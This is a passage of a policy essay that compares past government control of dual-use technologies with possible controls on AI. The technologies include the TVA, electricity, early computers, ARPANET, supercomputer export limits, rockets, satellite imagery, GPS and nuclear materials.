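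About 18,000 workers came to build the factory and the dam. The factory made its first nitrates two weeks after the armistice, according to a University of Houston history, and the dam produced no electricity until September 1925. The government had spent $130 million on a weapons plant it no longer needed.

In 1921 the car manufacturer Henry Ford offered $5 million for the complex, with the dam on a 99-year lease. He promised cheap fertiliser for farmers and an industrial city with a million jobs, and many local people and labour unions supported him. Senator George Norris of Nebraska wanted the government to keep the dam. According to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which now runs it, Norris called Ford's bid the "greatest gift ever bestowed upon mortal man since salvation was made free". Ford withdrew in 1924 after a long fight in Congress. Congress then passed two of Norris's bills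 for public operation, but Presidents Coolidge and Hoover vetoed them. In May 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt signed a third, which created the TVA as an independent federal agency responsible for developing the whole valley.

The argument was about whether a company or a civilian agency should have the dam, and the Army was not a serious contender. The TVA used the nitrate plant to make fertiliser and sold cheap power to the region. In the Second World War it also supplied aluminium smelters and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so the armed forces got the electricity they needed without owning the dam.

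Kim reports that some people now want an agency like the TVA for AI. It would help manage computing capacity, power supplies and data, along with AI models for nuclear fusion, codebreaking and national defence. Public computing centres could widen access to AI, as the TVA did with electricity. But a state that owned the codebreaking and defence models would have good reason to keep them to itself.

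### How electricity changed warfare

Armies and navies used electricity from the start, but it developed mainly in civilian hands. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) ask how such a technology came to matter so much in war. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects war through the whole economy, whereas most studies of military innovation look at a single weapon, such as the submarine.

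Electricity improved armed forces in many ways. Searchlights guarded harbours at night, the telegraph and telephone coordinated large armies, and electric controls let one officer aim and fire all of a battleship's guns together. Electricity also made factories more productive. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain began the First World War with 154 aeroplanes and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe attribute this growth partly to cheap electricity.

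These changes took decades because factories had to reorganise their machinery and armed forces had to train electricians and change their habits. The US Navy needed about 15 years to make full use of radio, partly because captains disliked receiving orders from the shore.

Civilians had many more uses for electricity than soldiers did, so most of the engineers, money and new ideas were outside the armed forces. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a military can exploit a general-purpose technology only if its country has a strong civilian industry in that technology. In their comparison of Russia with Britain, the Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and few skilled workers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, Russian units lacked the equipment and training to encrypt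 their messages, and the Germans learned their marching orders and captured about 100,000 men.

Russia might have done badly because it was poorer and less well organised. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills, and find that Russia nearly kept up with Britain. The comparison helps but is not decisive, since it involves only two countries and Russia's submarines relied on German engines.

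People at the time were also poor at predicting which uses of electricity would matter. Writers imagined electric rays that would destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". A government that had tried in 1890 to reserve the military uses of electricity for itself would probably have restricted the wrong inventions.

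The nearest thing to confinement came during the First World War, when the War Industries Board, which managed American production, rationed scarce electricity by restricting civilian use in important industrial centres to leave more for arms factories.

Ding and Dafoe predict that AI's many modest improvements to intelligence, logistics, communications and manufacturing will matter more than AI weapons. They expect the largest military effects to take decades, arriving around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timetable. They also expect the advantage to go to countries with many engineers who can adapt AI to particular jobs, rather than to those with a few star researchers. Horowitz had suggested that if companies kept driving AI, it could spread quickly to other countries' armies and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe think the gaps could persist, because buying a technology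 is much easier than learning to use it throughout an army.

If they are right, a military that took exclusive control of AI would weaken itself by cutting itself off from the civilian industry it depends on. The argument is weaker against milder restrictions. A government could keep each new model to itself for a year while the rest of the country built products with older ones, and the country would still have plenty of AI engineers.

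The timetable looks too slow for AI. Mythos could find software flaws as soon as Anthropic had trained it, and Project Maven has already shrunk targeting teams. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that recent general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than earlier ones. Their theory also assumes that people do the work of adapting the technology. People had to redesign factories for electric motors, but an AI system may be able to do much of the equivalent work itself, and a military with such a system would need fewer civilian engineers.

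### The Army's computer

Electronic computers began with military money. During the Second World War, Britain built Colossus to break German ciphers, and the US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, meant to calculate tables for aiming artillery. In a report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace the American commercial computer industry to these two machines.

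Britain dismantled most of its Colossus machines after the war and kept their existence secret until the 1970s, but this did not stop others, including people in Britain, from developing computers. The US Army showed ENIAC to the press in February 1946. That summer the University of Pennsylvania, where ENIAC was built, taught a course on computer design to people from companies, universities and government laboratories, including a British mathematician who went home and built a computer at Cambridge. ENIAC's chief designers, J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, had left the university after a dispute over patents and started a company, which delivered its UNIVAC computer to the US Census Bureau in 1951.

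The Army had several reasons not to keep the computer to itself. It wanted artillery tables, and it lost nothing if others could calculate too. The people who understood the machine were civilians, who could resign and take their knowledge with them. Officials also had little idea what computers would become. Ding and Dafoe mention a Commerce Department survey from the late 1940s that estimated about 100 large computers would meet the whole country's needs.

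The government kept paying for much of the research, and companies sold the results to everyone. By the 2000s, McLoughlin and Fergusson write, the relationship had largely reversed, and the military relied on commercial products that it had once paid others to invent. With AI, companies already hold the knowledge, as Eckert and Mauchly did. But nobody in government now thinks the country needs only 100 AI systems, so officials have a motive for control that the Army lacked in 1946.

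### From ARPANET to the internet

In 1969 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) connected computers at four research sites in California and Utah. The network, ARPANET, let scientists use one another's machines. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the RAND research institute, Vermeer (2024) describes how ARPANET's developers shared ideas in open memos called Requests for Comments. Few people could join the network, but anyone could read the design for TCP/IP, the rules that let separate networks exchange data, which two of the developers published in 1974.

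The US government restricted its early computer networks to approved users for about two decades, but the restriction did not last. ARPANET served the Defense Department, its contractors and selected universities. The National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that ran the main American research network from the mid-1980s, barred most commercial traffic until the early 1990s.

Officials chose to end the restrictions on who could use the internet. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its own traffic to a separate network, which protected military messages without keeping everyone else off the original one. The National Science Foundation told its regional networks to look for commercial customers, because more users would spread the cost. It also adopted policies that encouraged companies to build their own long-distance networks. In 1995 it stopped paying for its network and left those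 companies to carry the traffic.

The government lost some control when it opened the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the private body that develops the internet's technical standards, later refused an American request to change those standards to make lawful wiretapping easier. Governments kept power over the cables, equipment and companies within their borders, and Vermeer finds that physical things are generally much easier to govern than information. The same distinction applies to AI chips, which are physical, and model weights, which are information.

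Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, compares information technologies with weapons that kill directly. States have signed binding treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but have agreed only to voluntary limits on cyberattacks. Dumbacher expects AGI to follow the same path as cyberattacks, because the harm done by information is hard to see and its uses are hard to separate. This forecast concerns agreements between states, and any one government could still restrict AI on its own territory.

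Opening the internet to the public also benefited the government, because a network becomes more useful to each member as others join. A government's AI model does not get better at planning an operation when the public can use it too, although wide use may strengthen the industry that builds the next model.

### Supercomputers and a limit that kept moving

The US government tried to keep fast computers from foreign weapons designers, but never from Americans. Before the 1990s there were only a few supercomputers in the world, and American companies made almost all of them. Engineers used them to design aircraft and simulate nuclear explosions. Companies needed a licence to export any machine faster than a limit the government set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

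| Date | Speed above which an export needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 onward are the speed limits for computers that countries such as China and Russia could buy without a licence. Close allies could buy faster machines without one, and Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about a decade.

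Ordinary computers were catching up with the old limits. The Arms Control Association noted that a new desktop computer in 1999 ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, close to the supercomputer limit of five years earlier. By 2004 most new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, a Russian military laboratory would have needed an American licence to buy any of them.

Buyers could also connect many slower machines into a cluster. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from openly sold parts, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The auditors called the controls ineffective. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told them that a cluster was harder to run than to build, so a single fast machine was still worth having.

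Technology did not force every increase, however. Computer makers pressed for higher limits, and officials sometimes accepted their claims without checking. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no good evidence for a key study behind the 1996 increase, which had claimed that such machines were already beyond control. Japan and Germany had similar export rules, and Russia, China and India could not build comparable machines in quantity. After that increase, approved licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 17 American computers illegally, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine.

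The government justified the 2002 increase in the export limit by predicting that ten named companies would soon sell machines of about 190,000 MTOPS. Auditors contacted all ten for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only one was making such machines. So the limit sometimes rose before ordinary products had reached it.

Officials tied the limit to the speed of the computers on sale, so it rose past the levels that had made supercomputers worth controlling, even though their military uses were as dangerous as before. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, simulating nuclear blasts required between about 10,000 and 21,000 MTOPS, and modelling nuclear weapons in three dimensions required between 46,000 and 76,000. By 2002 a Chinese buyer could import a machine fast enough for both without a licence. This work also requires secret data from real nuclear tests, but China had such data.

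Historians and analysts disagree about what Cold War export controls achieved. McLoughlin and Fergusson think the controls worked, citing the backward state of Soviet-bloc technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that the list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement, and that the Soviet Union still got important technologies. Observers in 1998 thought Russia was three to ten years behind the West in building computers. The controls may explain some of that gap, but the Soviet economy had many other problems.

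### What this means for limits on AI compute

Some AI rules also set a limit on compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives the developer extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that this limit is fixed, while the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, training compute grows 64-fold in three years. A limit that covers only a few of the strongest models today would soon cover many ordinary ones, just as a supercomputer limit of 1,500 MTOPS would soon have covered office computers.

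With AI there is also pressure to lower the limits, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take an eighth as many three years later. It would then fall well below the limit while being just as dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) expects regulators to have reasons both to raise and to lower such limits, and suggests that they either revise the number themselves or let it change by a fixed rule. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recommends a review at least once a year.

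Developers could also get round a compute limit by splitting the training among several sites or organisations, or by relying on distillation, much as buyers got round the supercomputer rules with clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulators rely on the figures that companies report and have no independent way to check them. James Lewis, who worked on the supercomputer rules at the Commerce Department, sees the same pattern in today's limits on AI chips. He recalls in *H200* that buyers could combine weaker chips that the rules did not cover, and officials had to keep updating the limit.

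A limit that rises with the frontier only delays the public's access to each model, as the supercomputer limit delayed exports of each generation of machines. To confine a dangerous ability permanently, a government would have to keep the limit at the point where the danger begins, even after ordinary computers had passed it. It would then have to police equipment that millions of people own, which American officials never tried to do with computers.

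## Spaceflight, satellite images and satellite navigation

Rockets are much easier to police than computers, because few organisations can build one and nobody can launch one secretly. Private spaceflight, which came up in the LessWrong exchange about government AI projects, therefore developed late. Sputnik reached orbit in 1957, but no American company launched a satellite under its own licence until 1989.

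### Missiles and their customers

The first satellite launchers were missiles. The Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit on the R-7, a rocket meant to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. America's Atlas and Titan launchers also began as intercontinental missiles, and the Delta was developed from a shorter-range one. A missile needs a heat shield for its warhead and follows a different path, but its engines, tanks and much of its guidance are similar to a satellite launcher's. A government that let a company build satellite launchers therefore let it come close to building long-range missiles.

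This problem ruined OTRAG, a West German company that wanted to sell cheap launches to poorer countries. *Space Commercialization and the New Entrepreneurs* (Michaud, 1986) recounts that OTRAG obtained a launch site in Zaire in 1976 that was a third the size of Colorado. The Soviet Union and other countries accused the company of developing military rockets, and it had to leave in 1979. It moved its tests to Libya, which worried the US government, and left by the end of 1981.

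Governments were also almost the only customers for launchers. Between 1963 and 1982, American manufacturers built them only under contract to NASA or the Defense Department, according to *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now licenses launches. A company that wanted a satellite in orbit paid NASA, which bought a launcher and supervised the flight.

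The public could still benefit from satellites because private companies owned them and sold the service to anyone, while government agencies kept control of the rockets. In 1962 Congress authorised a privately funded company, COMSAT, to carry America's overseas satellite communications, and in the early 1970s other companies began to set up domestic satellite networks. Michaud estimated the world market at about $4 billion in 1985.

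That arrangement gave the United States power over foreign satellites. In the early 1970s, the United States would launch Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. European governments then paid for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. By the mid-1980s, NASA was losing customers to Ariane.

### How companies began to launch

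In September 1982 Space Services, a Texas company, launched the first privately funded American rocket, Conestoga, from an island off the Texas coast. Its motor came from a Minuteman nuclear missile. No law forbade the flight, but Congress had put no agency in charge of approving it, so the company had to deal with 18 agencies and 22 statutes, the FAA reports. The State Department treated the launch as an export because the rocket was leaving the country, and required a munitions licence.

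In 1983 President Reagan ordered the government to limit its licensing of private launches to what public safety and its national and international obligations required. The Commercial Space Launch Act of October 1984 made the Department of Transportation responsible for licensing, required companies to carry insurance and helped them use government launch sites. Some in Congress had wanted the Commerce Department to do the licensing, but Reagan preferred Transportation because it had experience of deregulating airlines and railways.

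The Act produced no launches at first, because NASA was selling Space Shuttle flights for much less than they cost. The government had also decided to stop buying nearly all its other rockets. In *Commercial Space News Briefing*, Transportation Secretary Dole (1986) concluded that the subsidised Shuttle was a bigger obstacle than regulation and had forced companies "into a losing contest against their own government". The state kept its monopoly for two years after Congress opened the business to everyone.

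The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew and grounding the fleet. Satellites were already waiting for flights. In August Reagan announced that NASA would "no longer be in the business of launching private satellites" (Reagan Library, 1986). He made exceptions for satellites that needed the Shuttle or mattered to foreign policy. In 1988 he told federal agencies to buy launches from companies.

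Companies still feared that one accident could bankrupt them. The Space Review's *Congress and commerce in the final frontier (part 1)* describes how Congress dealt with this in November 1988. A launch company would insure itself against claims from the public up to $500 million, and the government would cover up to another $1.5 billion. In August 1989 McDonnell Douglas made the first licensed commercial launch to orbit, using a Delta rocket, which the government had paid to develop.

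Officials opened the launch business because they needed more launches than NASA could provide and did not want to lose customers to Europe, not because they had decided that rockets were harmless. AI policy could change for similar reasons if a government could not supply its own agencies or if customers were leaving for foreign models.

Private human spaceflight began in 2004, when the FAA licensed a California company, Scaled Composites, to fly a piloted rocket plane. On 21 June its SpaceShipOne carried Mike Melvill just above 100 kilometres, a common definition of the edge of space, and back. In September 2008, after three failures, SpaceX's Falcon 1 became the first privately developed liquid-fuelled rocket to reach orbit. The Space Review reported at the time that SpaceX already had a $278 million NASA agreement to help develop its Dragon capsule. Dragon flew NASA astronauts in 2020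 and a crew of private citizens in 2021.

In private spaceflight, companies own and operate the rockets, but the government remained a major source of money. By June 2026 the FAA had licensed or permitted more than 1,170 launches and re-entries, and none had injured a member of the public.

### The controls on rockets

The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was a compromise in which each state agreed to authorise its companies' activities in space and supervise them continuously. The United States therefore could not simply abolish launch licences without breaking the treaty. No comparable treaty obliges governments to license AI companies.

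To get a licence, an American launch company has to show that its flight will not endanger the public, and the FAA consults the Defense and State Departments on national security and foreign policy. The company can then sell space on its rocket to almost any customer whose satellite passes review.

The rules on sharing rocket technology are much tighter. Rockets and their technical data fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on weapons exports. A rocket company generally cannot show a foreign engineer detailed designs without the department's permission, even inside its own factory in California. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum count as Americans for this purpose, but someone on an ordinary work visa does not. A foreign company can therefore buy a launch without learning how the rocket works. AI companies can similarly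 sell a model's answers without releasing its weights.

These controls are not always strictest for the most dangerous activity. For launches of American satellites in countries such as Russia, Congress required government monitors and made the satellite's manufacturer pay for them. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) noted that the manufacturer had to guard a specially made table in Russia even after workers had moved the satellite off it. Yet no law required anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers when they discussed adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

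### Satellites as munitions

Satellites cannot destroy a city, but from 1976 the United States generally controlled exports of commercial satellites as if they were arms. In 1988 it began letting Chinese rockets launch American satellites. After the Tiananmen Square killings, each of these launches needed a presidential waiver, and armed guards protected the satellite until lift-off. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, which has more flexible rules.

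That February a Chinese rocket crashed with a satellite made by the American company Loral. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more flights. Engineers from Loral and another American manufacturer, Hughes, joined a review of the crash without the US licence they needed to discuss the rocket. Officials feared that their advice would also improve Chinese missiles, and both companies paid heavy fines. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, notes that the offence mainly concerned the rocket, which the satellite's export licence did not cover. Members of Congress nevertheless blamed the looser satellite rules.

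A 1998 law returned commercial satellites to the munitions list from March 1999 and took away the President's power to remove them. Satellites became the only dual-use goods that the government was legally required to treat as arms, whatever the Defense Department thought of the risk.

Manufacturers soon complained that the rules were ruining them. American companies' share of the world market for building satellites fell from 63 per cent in 1996–1998 to 41 per cent in 2002–2005. An Air Force study in 2007 attributed part of the fall to the rules, and the companies it surveyed estimated that they had lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales over about three years. The French manufacturer Alcatel advertised satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no American parts that would make them subject to the US rules.

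Hoffner gives good reasons to doubt that the rules caused the fall:

- Manufacturers' revenue appears in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998 came from satellites ordered under the earlier munitions rules.
- The telecommunications industry crashed in the early 2000s, and several American satellite companies went bankrupt.
- The American share recovered to 69 per cent in 2013, while the strict rules were still in force.

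The best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite also turned out to contain American parts whose suppliers had failed to get licences. Hoffner accepts that the share might have been even higher under looser rules, and the paperwork clearly cost companies money. But the later figures do not fit the familiar story that export controls handed the industry to Europe.

The stronger argument against the rules is that they did little for security. The Departments of Defense and State found "no noticeable benefit" from controlling widely available satellites as munitions, since buyers could get equivalent ones elsewhere. Strict rules also made foreign companies avoid American parts, so US officials knew less about what other countries were building. These findings call for some caution because the administration was already campaigning for looser rules, but they are more credible because defence ministries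 rarely volunteer that a weapons control is useless.

Congress gave the President back his authority in 2013, and most commercial communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in November 2014. Military satellites, the most capable imaging satellites and help with foreign launches stayed on the munitions list. The ban on sales to China also continued, which Hoffner thinks made the change politically possible.

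### Pictures from orbit

The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from orbit in 1960, with satellites that dropped capsules of film for aircraft to catch. It kept the programme secret for decades, and did not admit until 1992 that the agency running its spy satellites existed. Civilians had Landsat, a series of NASA satellites that began in 1972. Its first pictures showed details about 80 metres across, which was enough to make out a large field but too coarse to count tanks.

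A 1984 US law allowed companies to apply for licences to run imaging satellites but required them to sell their data to every customer on the same terms. No market developed, and in 1992 Congress let them sell to whomever they chose at market prices. By then France had been selling images with 10-metre detail for six years, and Russia was offering sharper ones from its old spy satellites. The first American commercial satellite with one-metre detail, Ikonos, reached orbit in 1999.

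The government then gradually let the public have sharper pictures. For years it barred American companies from selling images sharper than half a metre to ordinary customers, and in 2014 it lowered the limit to a quarter of a metre. Anyone can now buy images as sharp as those only intelligence agencies once had, but the agencies still have better ones. In 2019 President Trump published an American spy satellite picture of a damaged Iranian launch pad, and outside experts estimated that it showed details as small as about 10 centimetres.

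Licences also let the government order companies to limit what they photograph or sell, a power known as shutter control. When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, officials instead bought exclusive rights to Ikonos's pictures of the country, at about $2 million for the first month. This kept the images from everyone else without a legal fight over press freedom.

NOAA, which licenses private imaging satellites, explained in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) why it was abandoning most of its limits. No private imaging satellites existed in 1992, but by 2020 more than 40 other countries had imaging systems in space. American companies could not sell images from radar satellites, which can see through cloud, with detail finer than 0.5 metres, while foreign competitors were selling 0.24 metres. NOAA reasoned that if it relaxed each limit only after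 foreign companies had passed it, American companies could at best match them.

NOAA first proposed to sort satellites by how dangerous their pictures might be. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule sorts satellites by whether anyone else already supplies similar data.

| Tier | Who else can supply similar data | What the US government may require |
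|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources outside US control, such as foreign companies | Only the minimum conditions set by law, with no shutter control |
| 2 | Only other American licence holders | Shutter control, and limits on photographing other satellites in detail |
| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions, plus special limits for one year, which officials can extend to three |

The special limits can last longer than three years only if the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State requests it. A Tier 2 satellite can move to Tier 1 as soon as a foreign competitor matches its capabilities.

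NOAA reasoned that restricting an American company prevents no harm if an enemy can buy the same picture abroad. It did not claim that Tier 1 pictures are safe. If officials applied that rule to AI, a company's model would lose its special limits once a foreign open-weight model matched it. For cyber capabilities, that could take less than a year, based on the British estimate of how far open models lag. The rule works less well where each extra supplier adds to the danger. An army needs only one source of a satellite picture, but criminals benefit from having many AI models to try, because one may have weaker safeguards than the rest.

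### Two signals from one system

Satellite imagery reached the public in steps, but each GPS satellite sent a basic civilian signal alongside a more precise military one. In September 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised that civilian aircraft could use GPS free of charge.

Tests had shown that the basic GPS signal was far more accurate than its designers expected, so the Defense Department decided to deliberately degrade it, a policy called Selective Availability. The department introduced coded errors on 25 March 1990, according to *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a set of US government briefing notes. The errors put a civilian receiver's position off by up to about 100 metres, but military receivers could remove them. Anthropic divides its customers between Fable and Mythos in a similar way.

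The policy had been in force for less than six months when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The American forces sent to the Gulf did not have enough military receivers, so they bought thousands of civilian ones. The department set the errors to zero in September and restored them the following July.

Civilians also learned to correct the errors. A receiver at a known position can measure the signal's error at any moment and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard built a network of such stations to guide ships, so one part of the government was paying to correct errors that another part was adding.

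Selective Availability was the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals. President Clinton said in 1996 that he intended to end it within a decade, and he did so at midnight on 1 May 2000. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (Clinton, 2000), he told civilians that their positions would be up to ten times more accurate. According to the official page *Selective Availability*, the government decided in 2007 to buy new satellites that could not degrade the signal. The armed forces kept their separate encrypted signals and can still jam civilian reception in a war zone.

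Governments also limited receivers to keep people from fitting cheap ones to missiles. For years, export rules treated a receiver as a munition if it worked both above about 18 kilometres and faster than about 1,000 knots. Manufacturers therefore built a cut-off into ordinary chips. Some applied it when a receiver passed either limit, so hobbyists' weather balloon trackers stopped working in the upper atmosphere. Few controls have reached millions of privately owned devices as this one did, and it worked because it removed a use that hardly any civilian wanted.

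Ending the degradation did not reassure other countries. European governments approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, despite American objections. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the mere possibility of losing GPS in a crisis led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive its GLONASS system and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They expect American restrictions on AI models to have the same effect, even on allies.

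Europe probably had other motives besides the fear of being cut off. Hoffner points out that European governments also wanted jobs and technical skills for their space industries, and they might have paid for Galileo even without that fear. Still, two years of undegraded GPS and decades of alliance had not persuaded them to rely on a system that the US military controlled. Most new phones combine several of these systems, so the United States can no longer deny the world satellite navigation by switching off GPS. Galileo kept the division between public and official users, with an encrypted service for users whom governments approve.

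### Armed forces as customers

Private companies now supply much of what armed forces use in space. The *Commercial Space Act of 1998* requires federal agencies, including the Defense Department, to buy launches from American companies. The Secretary of the Air Force can make exceptions case by case, for example when a private launch would conflict with national security. Missiles had been the only launchers available forty years earlier, but Congress also stopped agencies from turning surplus nuclear missiles into launchers unless they could certify, among other things, that this would be cheaper than buying a launch.

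Armed forces also came to use commercial satellites for communications. Iridium, a satellite telephone company, went bankrupt in 1999, and its owners planned to let its satellites burn up in the atmosphere. In December 2000 the Pentagon signed a $72 million contract for two years of service, which helped new owners keep the network running. Ukraine's army has depended heavily on SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

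That dependence let a company influence a war. In September 2022 SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Ukraine's Starlink service, and it has also bought a separate military version of the network, Starshield, from SpaceX. It did not respond to the refusal by trying to take Starlink away from civilian customers.

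## Nuclear energy and cryptography

The US government once came close to a monopoly of both nuclear energy and cryptography, the science of secret codes. In 1945 no other government could make an atomic bomb. In the 1960s its National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones, did nearly all the country's advanced work on codes. Nuclear weapons have never passed into private hands, but strong encryption now protects the messages of anyone with a phone. The government's early lead therefore can't explain why nuclear weapons stayed under state control while encryption did not.

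### A secret the physicists kept

Scientists began hiding nuclear research before any government told them to. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists soon realised that the process might be used to make an enormously powerful bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing. His first attempt failed, partly because he could not reach an agreement with the French team. But from June 1940, a committee of American scientists reviewed papers on fission before publication and held back the sensitive ones.

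Withholding the papers may have misled Germany. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that one of them showed graphite would work well in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and dismissed it. They relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water, and never obtained enough for their key experiments.

### The monopoly of 1946

A year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. Nobody could make a nuclear weapon without its permission. The Commission gave weapons to the armed forces only when the President told it to.

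Congress did leave room for research. The Commission could supply small amounts of nuclear material to laboratories and hospitals, but never enough to let one applicant build a bomb. In principle it could also license commercial uses, after reporting to Congress and waiting 90 days. But it could not license a commercial activity that produced new fissionable material. An ordinary uranium reactor always produces some plutonium, so no company could run a nuclear power station.

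Congress created a category of secret information called "restricted data", covering all information about making or using nuclear weapons, producing their materials, or generating nuclear power. A government document normally becomes secret when an official decides that it should be, but Quist explains that restricted data is "born classified", which means that it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it until the government releases it. The rule applies even to people who have never worked for the government, so a physicist working alone could write down an idea and then have no right to show it to a colleague, or even to keep it.

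The first draft of the law would have left basic science free and restricted only technical details. Legislators found it hard to draw that line, and news of Soviet spying in Canada in early 1946 made them more cautious. They allowed the death penalty, if a jury recommended it, for passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States. They also cut allies off from the data, including Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project. Britain had to develop its own weapon, which it tested in 1952.

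### Reactors for companies

Congress reversed part of this policy after eight years, for the same Cold War reasons that had led to it. According to Walker and Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010), officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would lead in civilian nuclear power and win influence over countries that needed electricity. They also wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses, but were not especially worried about running out of energy. Companies complained that they could not develop reactors without the secret data.

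The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence. A company needed a construction permit, which the Atomic Energy Commission granted if it accepted the company's safety analysis, and, once the plant was complete, a licence to load fuel and start the reactor. Reactor technology was changing too fast for fixed standards, so the Commission did not require final designs before construction. It issued permits on "reasonable assurance" that the company could solve the remaining problems.

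Electricity companies were cautious about nuclear power because their executives worried about cost and accidents. By August 1955 only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build nuclear plants, and two of those were willing to go ahead without government help. In 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability and promised public money for damage beyond what private insurers would cover, as it later did for rocket launches.

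The Commission was still making weapons while it promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1956 it let a group led by Detroit Edison start building an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, despite its safety advisers' reservations. In 1974 Congress split up the Commission and gave a separate agency the job of regulating civilian plants. Governments that now want to win an AI race and also license AI models have the same conflict of interest.

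Until 1964 the government also owned the fuel inside private reactors and charged companies for using it. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called mandatory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) let companies own enriched uranium and plutonium, but it did not change the Commission's power to regulate these materials, and companies still needed permission to hold them.

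| | After the 1946 Act | After the 1954 Act | After the 1964 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Government only | Government only | Government only |
| Power reactors | Government only | Companies with a licence | Companies with a licence |
| Reactor fuel | Government property | Government property, which licensed companies could use | Companies with a licence could own it |
| Secret technical data | Mainly people doing defence work | Also companies with security clearance | Also companies with security clearance |

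### Why uranium is easy to guard

The United States could open nuclear power to civilian use while keeping nuclear weapons restricted because the two need different materials. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, whereas weapons typically need about 90 per cent. A company with tonnes of reactor fuel still could not make a bomb from it without an enrichment plant.

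Enrichment is difficult because uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical. A plant has to separate them by a difference in weight of little more than 1 per cent, repeating the process many times. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing that much in uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about six tonnes of natural uranium if the waste still contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. The main wartime enrichment building at Oak Ridge was about half a mile long.

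Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside reactors. To extract it, workers dissolve intensely radioactive used fuel behind thick shielding, and the process releases gases that instruments can detect from far away. Inspectors can also weigh nuclear material, seal containers and check a plant's records against what it holds. Enriched uranium and plutonium are therefore an unusually good control point.

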